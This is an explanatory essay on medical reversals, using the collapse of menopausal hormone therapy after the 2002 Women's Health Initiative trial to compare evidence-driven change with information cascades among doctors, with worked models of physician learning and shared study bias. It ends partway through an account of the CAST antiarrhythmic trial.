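# When One Large Trial Ends an Established Medical Practice

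## Hormone therapy before 2002 and two ways a consensus can collapse

A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that a treatment already in use does not help, or does harm. Hormone therapy is among the best-known cases. In the 1990s millions of American women took hormones during and after menopause, many because they and their doctors believed that the drugs would prevent heart disease. In July 2002 researchers running a large trial reported that the standard combination did more harm than good, and within a year a great many women had stopped taking hormones. Doctors had held this belief for a decade or more, but it lost support within months. Perhaps they had good evidence for it and changed their minds when the trial provided better evidence. Or perhaps most of them had copied their colleagues, in which case the belief had never had much support and even weak evidence against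 it would have been enough to overturn it.

### Two hormones and two reasons to take them

Hormone therapy is estrogen, taken alone or with a second hormone, during or after menopause. American women's periods end at a median age of 51, and their ovaries begin to produce less estrogen some years earlier. By the time their periods end, 50 to 85 percent of women have hot flashes, according to *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996), a statement by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, the independent panel that advises American doctors on preventive care. About one woman in five has severe hot flashes. Estrogen relieves both hot flashes and vaginal dryness.

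A woman who still has her uterus takes a progestin, a drug that acts like the hormone progesterone, along with estrogen. Estrogen alone makes the lining of the uterus overgrow, which can lead to cancer. The Task Force cited a pooled analysis of 37 studies in which women who had used estrogen alone for five to ten years had almost six times the usual risk of this cancer, and those who had used it longer had more than nine times the risk. A progestin prevents the overgrowth. In PEPI, a three-year trial of 875 women, 34 percent of those on estrogen alone developed abnormal growth of the lining, compared with 2 percent or fewer of those who took a progestin too or took a placebo. A woman who has had her uterus removed has no lining to protect, so she takes estrogen alone. "Hormone therapy" therefore covers two treatments, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

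Doctors also prescribed hormone therapy for two purposes, to relieve menopausal symptoms and to prevent disease in healthy women. A woman with hot flashes can tell whether the drug works, but a healthy woman who takes it at 55 to prevent a heart attack at 70 never finds out, because she might not have had one anyway. *Guidelines For Postmenopausal Preventive Hormone Therapy*, Moy and Realini's 1993 review of advice from the American College of Physicians, argued that women with symptoms can expect a definite benefit, while nobody can promise a healthy woman that she will benefit. It concluded that doctors who recommend a drug to healthy people should therefore make sure that it does more good than harm.

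### How heart disease became a reason to prescribe

American regulators approved Premarin, an estrogen extracted from the urine of pregnant mares, in 1942 for hot flashes, not for prevention. The gynecologist Robert Wilson promoted a wider use in his best-seller *Feminine Forever* (1966), which described menopause as a deficiency disease that estrogen could reverse. *The HRT Boomerang* (Dopico, 2026), a history of the treatment, reports that drug companies paid for Wilson's book. By one estimate, the estrogen market grew from $17 million in 1962 to $69 million in 1973. In 1975 researchers linked estrogen to an eightfold increase in cancer of the uterine lining, and sales fell. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* recounts that the treatment became popular again in the 1980s, after doctors added a progestin.

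The idea that estrogen protects the heart rested at first on the observations that women have less heart disease before menopause than after it and that estrogen improves cholesterol levels. According to *A Prospective Study of Postmenopausal Estrogen Therapy and Coronary Heart Disease* (Stampfer, Willett and colleagues, 1985), investigators in an early trial gave estrogen to men who had already had a heart attack, but stopped when they saw more heart disease instead of less.

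Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome here, a measure that is easy to observe and stands in for the result that matters. PEPI needed only three years and 875 women because it measured things like cholesterol, which shifts in most people who take the drug. Heart attacks are much rarer, and a trial that counts them needs many thousands of women. Every hormone regimen in PEPI lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 7 to 10 percent, but the trial was too small to show whether women on hormones would have fewer heart attacks.

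For that, doctors in the 1990s relied on observational studies, in which researchers compare people who take a treatment with people who do not, without assigning the treatment. *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease* (Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues), for example, followed 59,337 American nurses for up to 16 years. The nurses and their doctors decided whether to use hormones, and the researchers recorded what happened afterwards.

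Studies of this kind agreed closely with one another. *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease* (1991) tried to pool them all. In 15 of the 16 studies that followed women forward in time, estrogen users had less heart disease, and the combined relative risk was 0.56, meaning that users had 56 percent of the risk of non-users. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well after allowing for chance, ran from 0.50 to 0.61. Because this range lies wholly below 1, the value for no difference, chance is a poor explanation of the result. By contrast, the evidence in the Task Force's statement on estrogen alone and death from uterine cancer gave a relative risk of 2.7 with an interval from 0.9 to 8.0, so there may have been no effect. A narrow interval does not rule out bias, however, because if every study had the same flaw, the pooled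 result would be precise but wrong.

People at the time knew about this danger. Women who took estrogen were thinner, richer and better educated than women who did not, and they exercised more and saw doctors more often. The Task Force listed these differences in 1996 and conceded that they might exaggerate the benefit, but thought them unlikely to account for effects so large and consistent. Moy and Realini had been warier, pointing out that the estimates came entirely from observational studies and that even sophisticated calculations could not correct for such biases.

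The expected benefit to the heart was the largest part of the case for giving hormones to healthy women. By the Task Force's figures, nearly half of postmenopausal women would develop coronary heart disease and 30 percent would die of it, while the lifetime risk of dying of breast cancer was 3 percent. A large enough benefit to the heart would therefore outweigh almost any plausible harm elsewhere. Modellers predicted that hormones would lengthen most women's lives even if they raised the risk of breast cancer by half.

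The public received a simpler account. The Los Angeles Times' *Estrogen Found to Reduce Risk of Heart Disease* reported that estrogen appeared to cut the risk almost in half, and quoted Meir Stampfer, an author of the study, urging people to pay more attention to its "cardio-protection". Official bodies were more guarded. The Task Force recommended only that doctors counsel women about risks and benefits, and the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, had opened its 1992 report, *The Menopause, Hormone Therapy, and Women's Health*, by remarking that few topics in women's medicine were as "fraught with confusion and controversy". *Attitudes of obstetricians and gynecologists toward hormone replacement therapy*, by contrast, found American specialists highly favourable, and examined psychological biases, such as a preference for the natural, as explanations for the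 remaining resistance. The consensus of the 1990s was therefore stronger among the doctors who wrote most of the prescriptions than in the guidelines.

Annual US prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women a year, according to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004). Most of the growth came from new tablets that combined both hormones, especially Prempro, which reached the market in 1995. More than a third of the patients were over 60. Since only about a fifth of women still have hot flashes four years after menopause, many of these older patients were probably taking hormones for some other reason. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that more than one in four American women used hormone therapy in the 1990s on the assumption that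 it would do more than treat menopause.

### July 2002

The test came from the Women's Health Initiative, a group of government-funded studies of more than 161,000 women. Between 1993 and 1998, researchers in one of its trials enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. They randomly assigned each woman to take either a daily dose of the two hormones in Prempro or a placebo, so that the groups differed only by luck at the start. They planned to continue until 2005. On May 31, 2002, the trial's safety board found that breast cancers in the hormone group had crossed a limit set in advance, and it recommended stopping. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the decision on July 9 in *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002), adding that women on hormones had also had more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, and that these harms outweighed the benefit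 of fewer hip fractures and colon cancers. About six million American women were taking the combination. Prescriptions fell month after month, and faith in estrogen's protective powers, as Taubes (2007) put it in the New York Times, "evaporated entirely".

Breast cancer was 26 percent more common in the hormone group, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1.26 (the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other). In absolute terms, this meant 8 more cases a year per 10,000 women. Together, these figures imply that the disease was uncommon to begin with, at about 30 cases a year per 10,000 women not taking hormones. Jacques Rossouw, who directed the Women's Health Initiative, told individual women not to be "unduly alarmed", but pointed out that risks this small add up to tens of thousands of cases across a population.

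Small absolute risks also limit what a doctor can learn from practice. By the NIH figures, 10,000 women on the combination would have 7 extra heart attacks in a year. A doctor with 500 such patients would see one extra heart attack about every three years and could not distinguish it from those that would have happened anyway. A benefit of the same size would have been just as hard to detect. Every doctor had first-hand knowledge of the therapy's effect on hot flashes, but almost none had such knowledge of its effect on heart disease, so their confidence about heart disease had to come from something other than their own practice.

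### Evidence that gives way, or copying that comes undone

The consensus may have come from research. On this account, doctors, or the experts who advised them, weighed the observational studies and the cholesterol results, drew a reasonable conclusion, and changed their minds when the 2002 trial supplied better evidence. In an evidence-driven collapse like this, people abandon a belief because new evidence outweighs the evidence that really did support it.

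The other possible source is other doctors. A year before the trial stopped, *The Economics of Iatroepidemics and Quakeries* (Bikhchandani, Chandra and colleagues, 2001) described how this might work. In its example, a cardiologist privately doubts that a patient needs an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, but has watched three equally competent colleagues order one in the same situation. Three opinions outweigh one, so the cardiologist orders it too. The decision is sensible, but it hides the doubt, so the next doctor sees four angiograms and can't tell that the fourth added no new information. Thousands of doctors can end up doing the same thing because of what the first two happened to think. Economists call this an information cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as a situation where a person's best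 choice no longer depends on their own information.

Doctors in a cascade can know that they are in one. They understand that a million angiograms may reflect very few independent judgements, and they go along because even two opinions are better than one. But they will drop the practice as soon as slightly better information appears, so a small piece of public information can make it collapse. This is called cascade unwinding.

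The two explanations differ on how large a study must be to end a consensus. If the consensus rests on real evidence, a small or doubtful study should shift practice a little, and only a large and trustworthy one should overturn it. In a cascade, the 2001 paper suggests, information worth about three physicians' opinions could be enough to sway everyone. A randomized trial of 16,608 women is big enough to end either kind of consensus, so the collapse of 2002 cannot show by itself which kind this was. Doctors' responses to earlier contrary studies that were smaller or weaker are more revealing. If doctors had merely been copying one another, one of those studies should have been enough to end the consensus.

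The two explanations also differ on which treatments doctors should abandon. Doctors who follow the evidence have reason to stop giving the combined pill to healthy women to protect their hearts, but much less reason to change anything else. The trial did not address short-term relief of symptoms, and a separate trial of estrogen alone was still running because its balance of risks and benefits remained unclear. Across medicine, treatments with weak evidence should be abandoned more easily than those with strong evidence. Under the cascade explanation, a treatment's vulnerability depends on how doctors came to choose it. The vulnerable practices are yes-or-no decisions whose results a doctor cannot easily see, a description that fits heart protection much better than relief of hot flashes. A doctor who realizes how little colleagues' habits had shown about whether the treatment worked might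 also start to doubt related uses that the trial never examined. However, a broad decline in use would be only weak evidence that doctors had been copying each other, because frightened patients can also cause one by stopping treatment themselves.

The two explanations also differ on how long the change should last. If evidence caused the collapse, the change should last as long as the evidence holds up, and later corrections should be roughly in proportion to later findings. If a cascade unwound, the doctors who abandon the treatment may also be copying one another, and modest news could send them back, though it would take more to do so if the collapse began with a strong trial than if it began with a rumour. Opinion had moved again by November 2025, when the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove its most prominent warning from these drugs. That shift does not by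 itself favour either explanation, because the test is whether the new data justified a change of that size.

Real cases can mix the two. A family doctor may copy a specialist who has read all sixteen studies, which passes on real information but adds none. The studies may also share a bias, so that sixteen results deserve little more weight than one. A single trial free of that bias could then rightly outweigh all sixteen. To an observer, this would look much like the end of a cascade, because in both cases a large and apparently well-supported consensus collapses after one study.

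## What models of physician learning predict when a new study appears

How much a new study changes what doctors do depends on how much information their current practice is already based on. Economists have modelled how doctors learn from patients and from one another, and the models differ widely on how much effect one study can have. In the 2001 paper that applied information cascades to medicine, Bikhchandani and colleagues traced the difference to whether the doctor is choosing an amount or making a yes-or-no decision.

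### Doses and yes-or-no decisions

In the paper's example, a doctor privately thinks that 100 milligrams of a drug is right but sees colleagues prescribing 200, and compromises on 150. The colleagues infer that the doctor would have prescribed even less without their influence, so they lower their own dose slightly, to about 190. Doctors thus learn part of each other's opinions from what they prescribe. Over many doctors and patients, these small adjustments bring the community to a dose that reflects what everybody knows. A doctor working alone could reach the same dose more slowly by trying slightly higher and lower doses.

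A yes-or-no choice has no intermediate option, such as a dose of 150 milligrams. A cardiologist who orders an angiogram only in deference to colleagues orders the same test as one who was sure from the start, so the order doesn't show how confident either was. Doctors also can't experiment cautiously by performing slightly less of an angiogram and observing the result. A doctor who expects to find little in the journals has no good reason to spend time searching them. Once every doctor is in this position, doctors stop learning from one another, however many of them there are.

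The distinction is not sharp, because a choice among a few fixed amounts can also stop learning. In their 2021 survey of the theory, Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example that is easy to restate in terms of doses. Either a low or a high dose is right, with equal probability, and each doctor's information points to the right one 70 percent of the time. The harm from a wrong dose grows with the square of the error, and giving the low dose when the high one is right counts as a harm of 1. If only these two doses exist, the first doctor follows the information, at an average harm of 0.30, and other doctors can infer that information from the choice. If a dose halfway between them is also available, it is always wrong, but only by half, so its harm is always 0.25. The first doctor therefore does better to choose it whatever the information was. Every later doctor faces the same choice and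 makes it the same way, so doctors learn nothing from each other's choices.

Learning continues only where doctors can adjust treatment in steps small enough to show what they think. They can't do this when deciding whether to start a healthy woman on hormones, because the choice is yes-or-no.

The equations in the 2001 paper, an unfinished draft, describe a hospital or group practice that learns mainly from its own patients, which is a different process from a cascade. Two new treatments, A and B, are available. The doctors always give the one that currently looks better, because they would think it unethical to give the other. Their initial impression of each treatment is equivalent to having seen α cures and β failures. After c real cures and d real failures, they expect a cure rate of (α + c) / (α + β + c + d).

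Doctors who learn this way can settle on the worse treatment. Suppose A cures 60 percent of patients and B cures 75 percent, but the doctors initially expect each to cure 50 percent, as if they had already seen five cures and five failures with each. They happen to try A first. After 20 patients and 12 cures, they expect A to cure 17/30, or 56.7 percent. They still expect B to cure 50 percent, so they have no reason to try it and may never discover that it is better. Doctors at another hospital who happened to start with B would stay with B. If the doctors at each hospital see only which treatment the other uses, and not how its patients fared, the difference can last indefinitely.

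A tiny study can change practice in this situation. A report that B had cured three patients out of four would raise the estimate for B to 8/14, or 57.1 percent, just above A. The report would matter this much because the doctors had a record for A and none for B, not because of copying. But this kind of lock-in requires doctors to see whether the treatment worked, as they could with hot flashes but not with heart disease.

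### How little holds up a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the general model. In its simplest version, people decide one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. The following illustration applies the model to doctors who must adopt or reject a treatment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each doctor's private information is right 70 percent of the time.

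A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. One favourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. When the first doctor adopts the treatment, everyone can infer a favourable signal. When the second also adopts it, everyone can infer another, provided that a doctor whose signal exactly offsets the first doctor's choice follows the signal. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4. A third doctor with an unfavourable signal divides this by 2.33, still finds odds of 2.33 to 1 in favour, and adopts. Every doctor from the third onward adopts regardless of their own signal, so their choices add no evidence, and the evidence behind ten thousand adoptions is still 5.4 to 1.

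Odds of 5.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 84 percent, so roughly one such cascade in six favours a bad treatment. If doctors toss a coin when the evidence is exactly balanced, the second adoption is weaker evidence, because the toss may have decided it. The odds then fall to about 3.1 to 1, and one cascade in four is wrong. Cascades also start early. Under the rule that gives odds of 5.4 to 1, the chance that one has begun is 58 percent after two doctors and about 99 percent after ten.

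A whole profession can end up following one admired specialist who is only slightly better informed than everyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders in their 2021 survey. If the first doctor's information is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, the second doctor does best to follow the first even when their own information disagrees, and so does every doctor after that. The odds that the profession is right are then the odds that the first doctor was right, about 2.4 to 1.

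A public study then appears, with evidence against the treatment worth three doctors' opinions. Its likelihood ratio is 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or 12.7. Set against the existing support of 5.4, it leaves odds of 2.3 to 1 against the treatment. In this version, a doctor with a favourable private signal now faces exactly even odds and may carry on, while a doctor with an unfavourable one, who had been going along with the others, stops. Doctors can therefore learn from each other's decisions again. The profession ends up rejecting the treatment about 95 percent of the time if it is bad, and about 41 percent of the time if it is good and the study was misleading. Under the coin-tossing rule, the support was only 3.1 before the study, so the same study makes everyone stop immediately.

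Three opinions of this quality are weak evidence by the standards of medical research. Researchers usually design a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A positive result from such a study has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, which is higher than the three opinions' combined ratio of 12.7. Nearly any competent study would therefore be large enough to end this cascade.

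According to the survey, a modest study that appears early can start a cascade, because doctors follow it and stop acting on what they know themselves. In some cases, their decisions are worse on average than they would have been without the study.

### A hundred independent opinions

Before the cascade paper, the leading account of how doctors learn was a 1993 model by the economists Phelps and Mooney. In *Diffusion of Information in Medical Care*, Phelps (1992) had arrived at slow-moving information by elimination, because the usual explanations fail to account for why doctors in different regions treat similar patients very differently. In the model, doctors form their first beliefs in medical school and hospital training, then adjust them in practice as they see how colleagues treat patients. Doctors in one area gradually come to a common standard. Areas still differ because training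 programmes produce doctors with different beliefs and their graduates do not spread evenly across the country.

Unlike in a cascade, everyone's information eventually enters the common view. Suppose 100 doctors have private information that is again right 70 percent of the time, and 70 of them favour a treatment while 30 oppose it. The 30 opposing opinions cancel 30 of the favourable ones, which leaves 40, and the likelihood ratio is 2.33 to the power of 40, or about 500 trillion. The study that ended the cascade divides this by 12.7. The odds are still about 40 trillion to 1 in favour, so no doctor has any reason to change. Bringing the odds back to even would take a study that provides as much evidence as 40 of these opinions.

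An outsider who counted prescriptions could not tell this profession from the one in the cascade. In both, nearly every doctor uses the treatment.

Bikhchandani and colleagues object that medical practice does not converge as the Phelps and Mooney model predicts. Glover reported in 1938 that tonsillectomy rates varied enormously across Britain, and he found almost the same variation ten years later, although paediatric societies had begun to discourage routine tonsillectomy. Neighbouring hospitals can also differ. Patients treated at Massachusetts General Hospital returned to hospital at 1.5 times the rate of similar patients at Yale, and those treated at Boston University's hospital returned at twice the Yale rate.

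The history of tonsillectomy also fits poorly with the cascade model. If a little public information can end a cascade, the advice of paediatric societies should have been more than enough, and the variation should not have lasted for decades. Something made the practice more resistant to change than either model implies.

### Many studies with one bias

The hundred opinions carried so much weight because the doctors' mistakes were independent of one another, which is not true of the errors in studies that share a bias.

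A standard formula shows the consequence. Suppose k studies each estimate the same effect, with a chance error of typical size σ, and all of them also contain one common error of typical size τ. The variance of their average, which measures how far it is likely to lie from the truth, is

τ² + σ²/k.

Adding studies shrinks σ²/k, the variance from chance error, towards zero but doesn't change τ², the variance from the bias the studies share. Statisticians do this arithmetic on the logarithms of risk ratios, where halving a risk and doubling it are changes of equal size. On that scale, a τ of 0.3 means that the shared bias typically multiplies or divides the risk ratio by about 1.35. If each study has a chance error of 0.2, the total uncertainty is 0.36 with one study and 0.30 with sixteen, and even a million studies would leave it at about 0.30.

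In a simplified version of the hormone case, the observational studies together give a risk ratio for heart disease of 0.60, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.05, about the precision implied by the 1991 pooled estimate's interval of 0.50 to 0.61. The trial gives a ratio of 1.29, the Women's Health Initiative's first published figure for coronary heart disease, with a standard error of 0.12. Each result is weighted by one divided by its variance. If the observational studies have no shared bias, they get a weight of 1/0.05², or 400, and the trial gets 1/0.12², or 69, so the trial changes the combined estimate little. If their shared bias has a standard deviation, τ, of 0.3, their weight falls to 1/(0.3² + 0.05²), or 11, and the trial largely determines the combined estimate.

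| Typical shared bias (τ) | Weight on the observational studies | Combined risk ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.86 | 0.73 to 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.06 | 0.87 to 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 1.16 | 0.93 to 1.45 |

The combined estimate rises above 1, from benefit to harm, when τ exceeds about 0.16. A bias of that size typically changes the risk ratio by less than a fifth. With a τ of 0.3, the combined estimate would still be 1.16 even after an unlimited number of further observational studies that found a risk ratio of 0.60.

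One study can therefore overturn a large literature even if no doctor imitated another and the earlier belief was reasonable. Before the trial, a doctor who allowed for a shared bias of 0.3 and had no other information would have been about 95 percent sure that hormones reduced heart disease at least somewhat. After the trial, the doctor would be about 91 percent sure that hormones increased it. Allowing for shared bias would have ruled out the near-certainty that so many agreeing studies seemed to justify.

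The weak point of the calculation is τ, which can't be estimated from the studies themselves because a common error shifts all their results in the same direction without making them disagree. Anyone using the calculation has to estimate τ from other evidence, such as how observational studies compared with trials on other questions, or what they know about the women who chose hormones. People who disagree about τ can reasonably reach very different degrees of confidence from the same sixteen studies.

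The disagreement between the studies and the trial is evidence about τ. Without shared bias, the gap between 0.60 and 1.29 would be almost six times its standard error, which essentially never happens by chance. A doctor who had assumed that τ was zero should therefore conclude that the assumption was wrong, or that the studies and the trial had measured the effect in different kinds of women, rather than settle on 0.67. Even with a τ of 0.3, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which is unusual, so the bias may have been larger than the illustration supposes.

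Any contrary information, including another observational study, can overturn a cascade. A consensus built on studies that share a bias should respond differently. Another observational study has the same bias and changes little, while a randomized trial without it can change a great deal, even if the trial is not enormous. With a τ of 0.3, a trial with the same result but a third as much information would have brought the combined estimate up to 1. With no shared bias, it would have taken a trial with more than eleven times as much.

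### How doctors respond to one another

The 2001 paper tests the contrast between doses and yes-or-no choices by comparing how much treatment varies from place to place. If doctors converge on doses but get stuck on procedures, surgery should vary more than drug treatment. The data seem to fit this prediction. Among 3,604 patients with high blood pressure at 67 hospitals, the use of each type of drug varied only moderately. Rates of bypass surgery and of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a balloon, varied much more. Angioplasty rates differed by as much as a factor of eight between American regions. Bypass surgery varied less than angioplasty, and Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this to the surgeon's freedom to choose the number of grafts.

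This is weak support. The data on drugs record whether a patient received a drug, which is itself a yes-or-no choice, not how much the doctor prescribed. The paper also compares drugs for high blood pressure with operations for heart attacks and blocked arteries, despite a caution in a footnote against comparing treatments given to different groups of patients. Its regional figures for heart-attack drugs cover only patients whom reviewers had judged ideal candidates, and doctors are more likely to agree about those patients.

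*The Formation and Evolution of Physician Treatment Styles* (Epstein and Nicholson, 2005) provides a better test of learning. It used records of 2.2 million Florida births between 1992 and 2003 to track how often individual obstetricians performed caesarean sections, after adjusting for the mothers' health. Each caesarean is a yes-or-no decision, but an obstetrician's readiness to perform one can change slightly, so colleagues who see many of these decisions can learn from them much as they would from doses. Rates varied two to three times as much among doctors within an area as between areas, contrary to Phelps and Mooney's account, in which obstetricians in the same area should become more alike. Where a doctor had trained explained less than 4 percent of the differences.

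Colleagues did have some influence. When the caesarean rate of the other doctors at a hospital was one standard deviation higher, a new obstetrician's rate rose by 6 percent and that of an obstetrician with 16 years' experience rose by 3 percent. This makes sense, because newcomers know less and have more to learn from others. But effects this small do not produce a common local standard or a cascade, in which a whole community quickly adopts the same practice.

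Cardiologists appear more adaptable. Molitor, in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, studied cardiologists who moved between regions with different habits. For each percentage point of difference between the old region and the new, a cardiologist's practice changed by 0.6 to 0.8 points in the first year, and then stopped changing. If they had been learning gradually from colleagues, the change should have continued for longer. The quick change could reflect immediate deference to local opinion, or the new hospital's equipment, staff and routines, which would affect a newcomer's practice whatever the newcomer believed.

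Doctors may also copy one another for reasons other than information. American courts often judge malpractice by what local doctors normally do, so an unusual choice carries a legal risk even if it is medically sound. Doctors may become better at a procedure when the people around them perform it often. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2010), in *Geographic variations in a model of physician treatment choice with social interactions*, show that either influence can produce regional habits. Their model predicts that a patient unlike most others in the area will tend to receive the treatment that suits the majority. In more than 500,000 Florida hospital stays, younger heart patients were indeed less likely to have angioplasty or bypass surgery at hospitals with many older patients. The evidence could not distinguish shared skill from pressure to conform.

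A new study has much less effect on this sort of imitation. In one of their numerical examples, a doctor whose two neighbours both use treatment A succeeds with it in 50 percent of suitable patients, and would succeed with treatment B in only 20 percent. A study that took 20 points off everyone's estimate of A would leave this doctor using A. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2021 survey, between cascades, which are fragile, and customs that are much sturdier because people who depart from them are penalized. Conformity could therefore explain why tonsillectomy persisted despite criticism. It also means that a practice's survival after a small contrary study does not show that good evidence supports it.

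A recent experiment supports the idea that doctors conform as well as learn. In *Physicians’ Responses to Other Physicians’ Online Drug Reviews*, Ibuka and Nakajima (2026) studied an online community where doctors rate drugs. They showed other people's evaluations to a random group of doctors and showed the rest none. Doctors who saw a reference score moved towards it more strongly than the simplest model of rational learning allows, and many gave exactly the same score. Neither their experience with the drug nor the label describing the score's source made much difference. In written comments, which take more effort, doctors moved only modestly, and those with less experience moved more, as expected if they were learning. Nothing is at stake when a doctor rates a drug online, so the experiment is better evidence about the opinions doctors express than about what they prescribe.

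### Whether information alone changes practice

If cascades are common in medicine, telling doctors about them should sometimes change what they do. The best-known example in the 2001 paper is tonsillectomy in Vermont. John Wennberg, who studied regional differences in medical care, found that 70 percent of children in the town of Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 20 percent in neighbouring Waterbury, according to Dartmouth Medicine's *Braveheart*. The state medical society then showed doctors in 13 hospital areas how much their rates differed. Tonsillectomies fell by 32 percent relative to the United States as a whole, mostly within a year. The ratio between the rates in the highest and lowest areas fell from 13 to 4.5.

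Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a study of seven hospitals by Dyck and colleagues (1977), in which a committee reviewed hysterectomies and made its findings known. The total number of hysterectomies fell, as did the number performed for reasons the committee considered unacceptable. In another project, all 23 heart surgeons in three northern New England states received figures on their patients' survival, took training in quality improvement and visited one another's hospitals. Deaths after bypass surgery were then 24 percent below the expected number. That project is evidence that surgeons can learn to operate better, but it has little bearing on whether they had been copying one another when they decided to operate.

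None of these studies had a formal experimental design, as the paper acknowledges. Vermont is the most striking case, and it has several possible explanations. One is that rates that are extreme in one year tend to be less extreme in the next, because chance helped to make them extreme. Chance can matter a lot when numbers are small. Epstein and Nicholson cite Hofer and colleagues (1999), who studied doctors who each treated about 16 patients with diabetes. At least 96 percent of the variation between those doctors in hospital admissions and outpatient visits came from chance or unmeasured differences between patients.

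This drift towards the average would have narrowed the gap without any feedback if the Vermont figures follow the areas that began highest and lowest, but not if they compare the highest and lowest areas in each period, because chance produces new extremes each time. Either way, the ratio of highest to lowest depends on only two areas, and a footnote in the 2001 paper rejects it as a basis for formal inference. Drift explains the 32 percent fall in the overall rate less well, unless the whole state started from an unusually high rate.

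The direction of the change is also puzzling, because doctors cannot tell which rate is right just from learning that rates differ. Doctors who learned nothing else might have operated less in Stowe and more in Waterbury, with little effect on the total. Such a large fall in the total suggests that they also heard a warning about unnecessary surgery, or that they became more careful once they knew the medical society was watching. The hysterectomy study is ambiguous in the same way, because a review committee both informs surgeons and supervises them.

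*Effect of information campaign by the mass media on hysterectomy rates* (1988) compared two Swiss cantons, which were not randomly assigned. In 1984, newspapers and broadcasters in Ticino ran a campaign about how often surgeons performed hysterectomies and how often women needed them. The rate there began to fall two months after the campaign started and dropped by 25.8 percent, while the rate in Bern, which had no campaign, rose by 1 percent. A fall that quick and large, without a similar fall in Bern, is hard to attribute to gradual drift. But the campaign addressed the public, so patients may have changed their minds before their doctors did.

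According to the 2001 paper, neither a mailed brochure on correct antibiotic prescribing nor visits from drug educators changed what doctors prescribed in a controlled trial by Schaffner and colleagues (1983). Bikhchandani and colleagues count this as a success for their model because, they argue, doctors had already converged on the right use of a drug and the advice had nothing to correct. But the model is hard to refute if it is supported both by a change in surgical practice and by a lack of change in prescribing. The trial's title also refers to three educational methods, and the 2001 paper gives results for only two. Moreover, whether to give an antibiotic is a yes-or-no choice, just like whether to remove a child's tonsils.

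Later trials show that information does affect antibiotic prescribing. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) pooled 56 randomized trials of audit and feedback, in which someone measures doctors' practice and reports the results to them. Feedback reduced the volume of antibiotics by 11 percent and unnecessary courses by 23 percent. It also reduced overlong courses by 13 percent, although the length of a course is a choice of amount, on which doctors should already have agreed. The larger effect on the decision to start treatment is in the direction the 2001 paper would predict, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and only four trials measured the length of courses.

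Feedback usually has a small effect across medicine. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review of 292 randomized trials, found a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points in how often health professionals did what they should. The average, weighted by study size, was 6.2 points. Feedback worked better when it compared people with the best performers and when it came through a respected colleague. That last result fits both learning and conformity. These percentage-point changes are not directly comparable with the 32 percent fall in Vermont's rate, but they suggest that Vermont was exceptional. Doctors in these trials mostly learned how their own practice compared with a standard or with other people's. They seldom received new evidence about whether a treatment worked, so the results leave open how strongly doctors react to a study that contradicts what they believe about a drug.

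## The trials that overturned practice

In April 1989, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. That month, the government announced that heart patients on these drugs in a randomized trial had died at more than twice the rate of similar patients on a placebo.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The beats may cause no symptoms, but patients with more of them have about four times the death rate, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. In the 1980s many doctors reasoned that removing the extra beats with a drug would prevent deaths. Regulators had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for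 milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors used them more widely. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, wrote that manufacturers marketed the drugs vigorously and played down the risk that the drugs themselves could disturb the heart's rhythm. Earlier trials of similar drugs had not found fewer deaths, but most had been small.

In June 1987 the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the reasoning. Its participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six early beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. Their average age was 61 and 18 percent were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Doctors first tried each patient on up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine), looking for one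 that removed at least 80 percent of the early beats. The trial recruited 2,309 patients and found an effective drug for 1,727, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989) in the New England Journal of Medicine. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these 1,727 patients to that drug or a matching placebo.

The investigators had planned to test statistically only for benefit. Before any results came in, the safety board demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added a limit for harm. In September 1988 its members saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. They chose not to learn which group was taking the drugs, because they thought the numbers were too small to act on. DeMets and Friedman later worked out that, if the clinics had reported every death promptly, the count would have been 22 against 10, a difference too small to cross the limit. By April 1989, 56 of the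 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs, although only 15 percent of the expected events had occurred.

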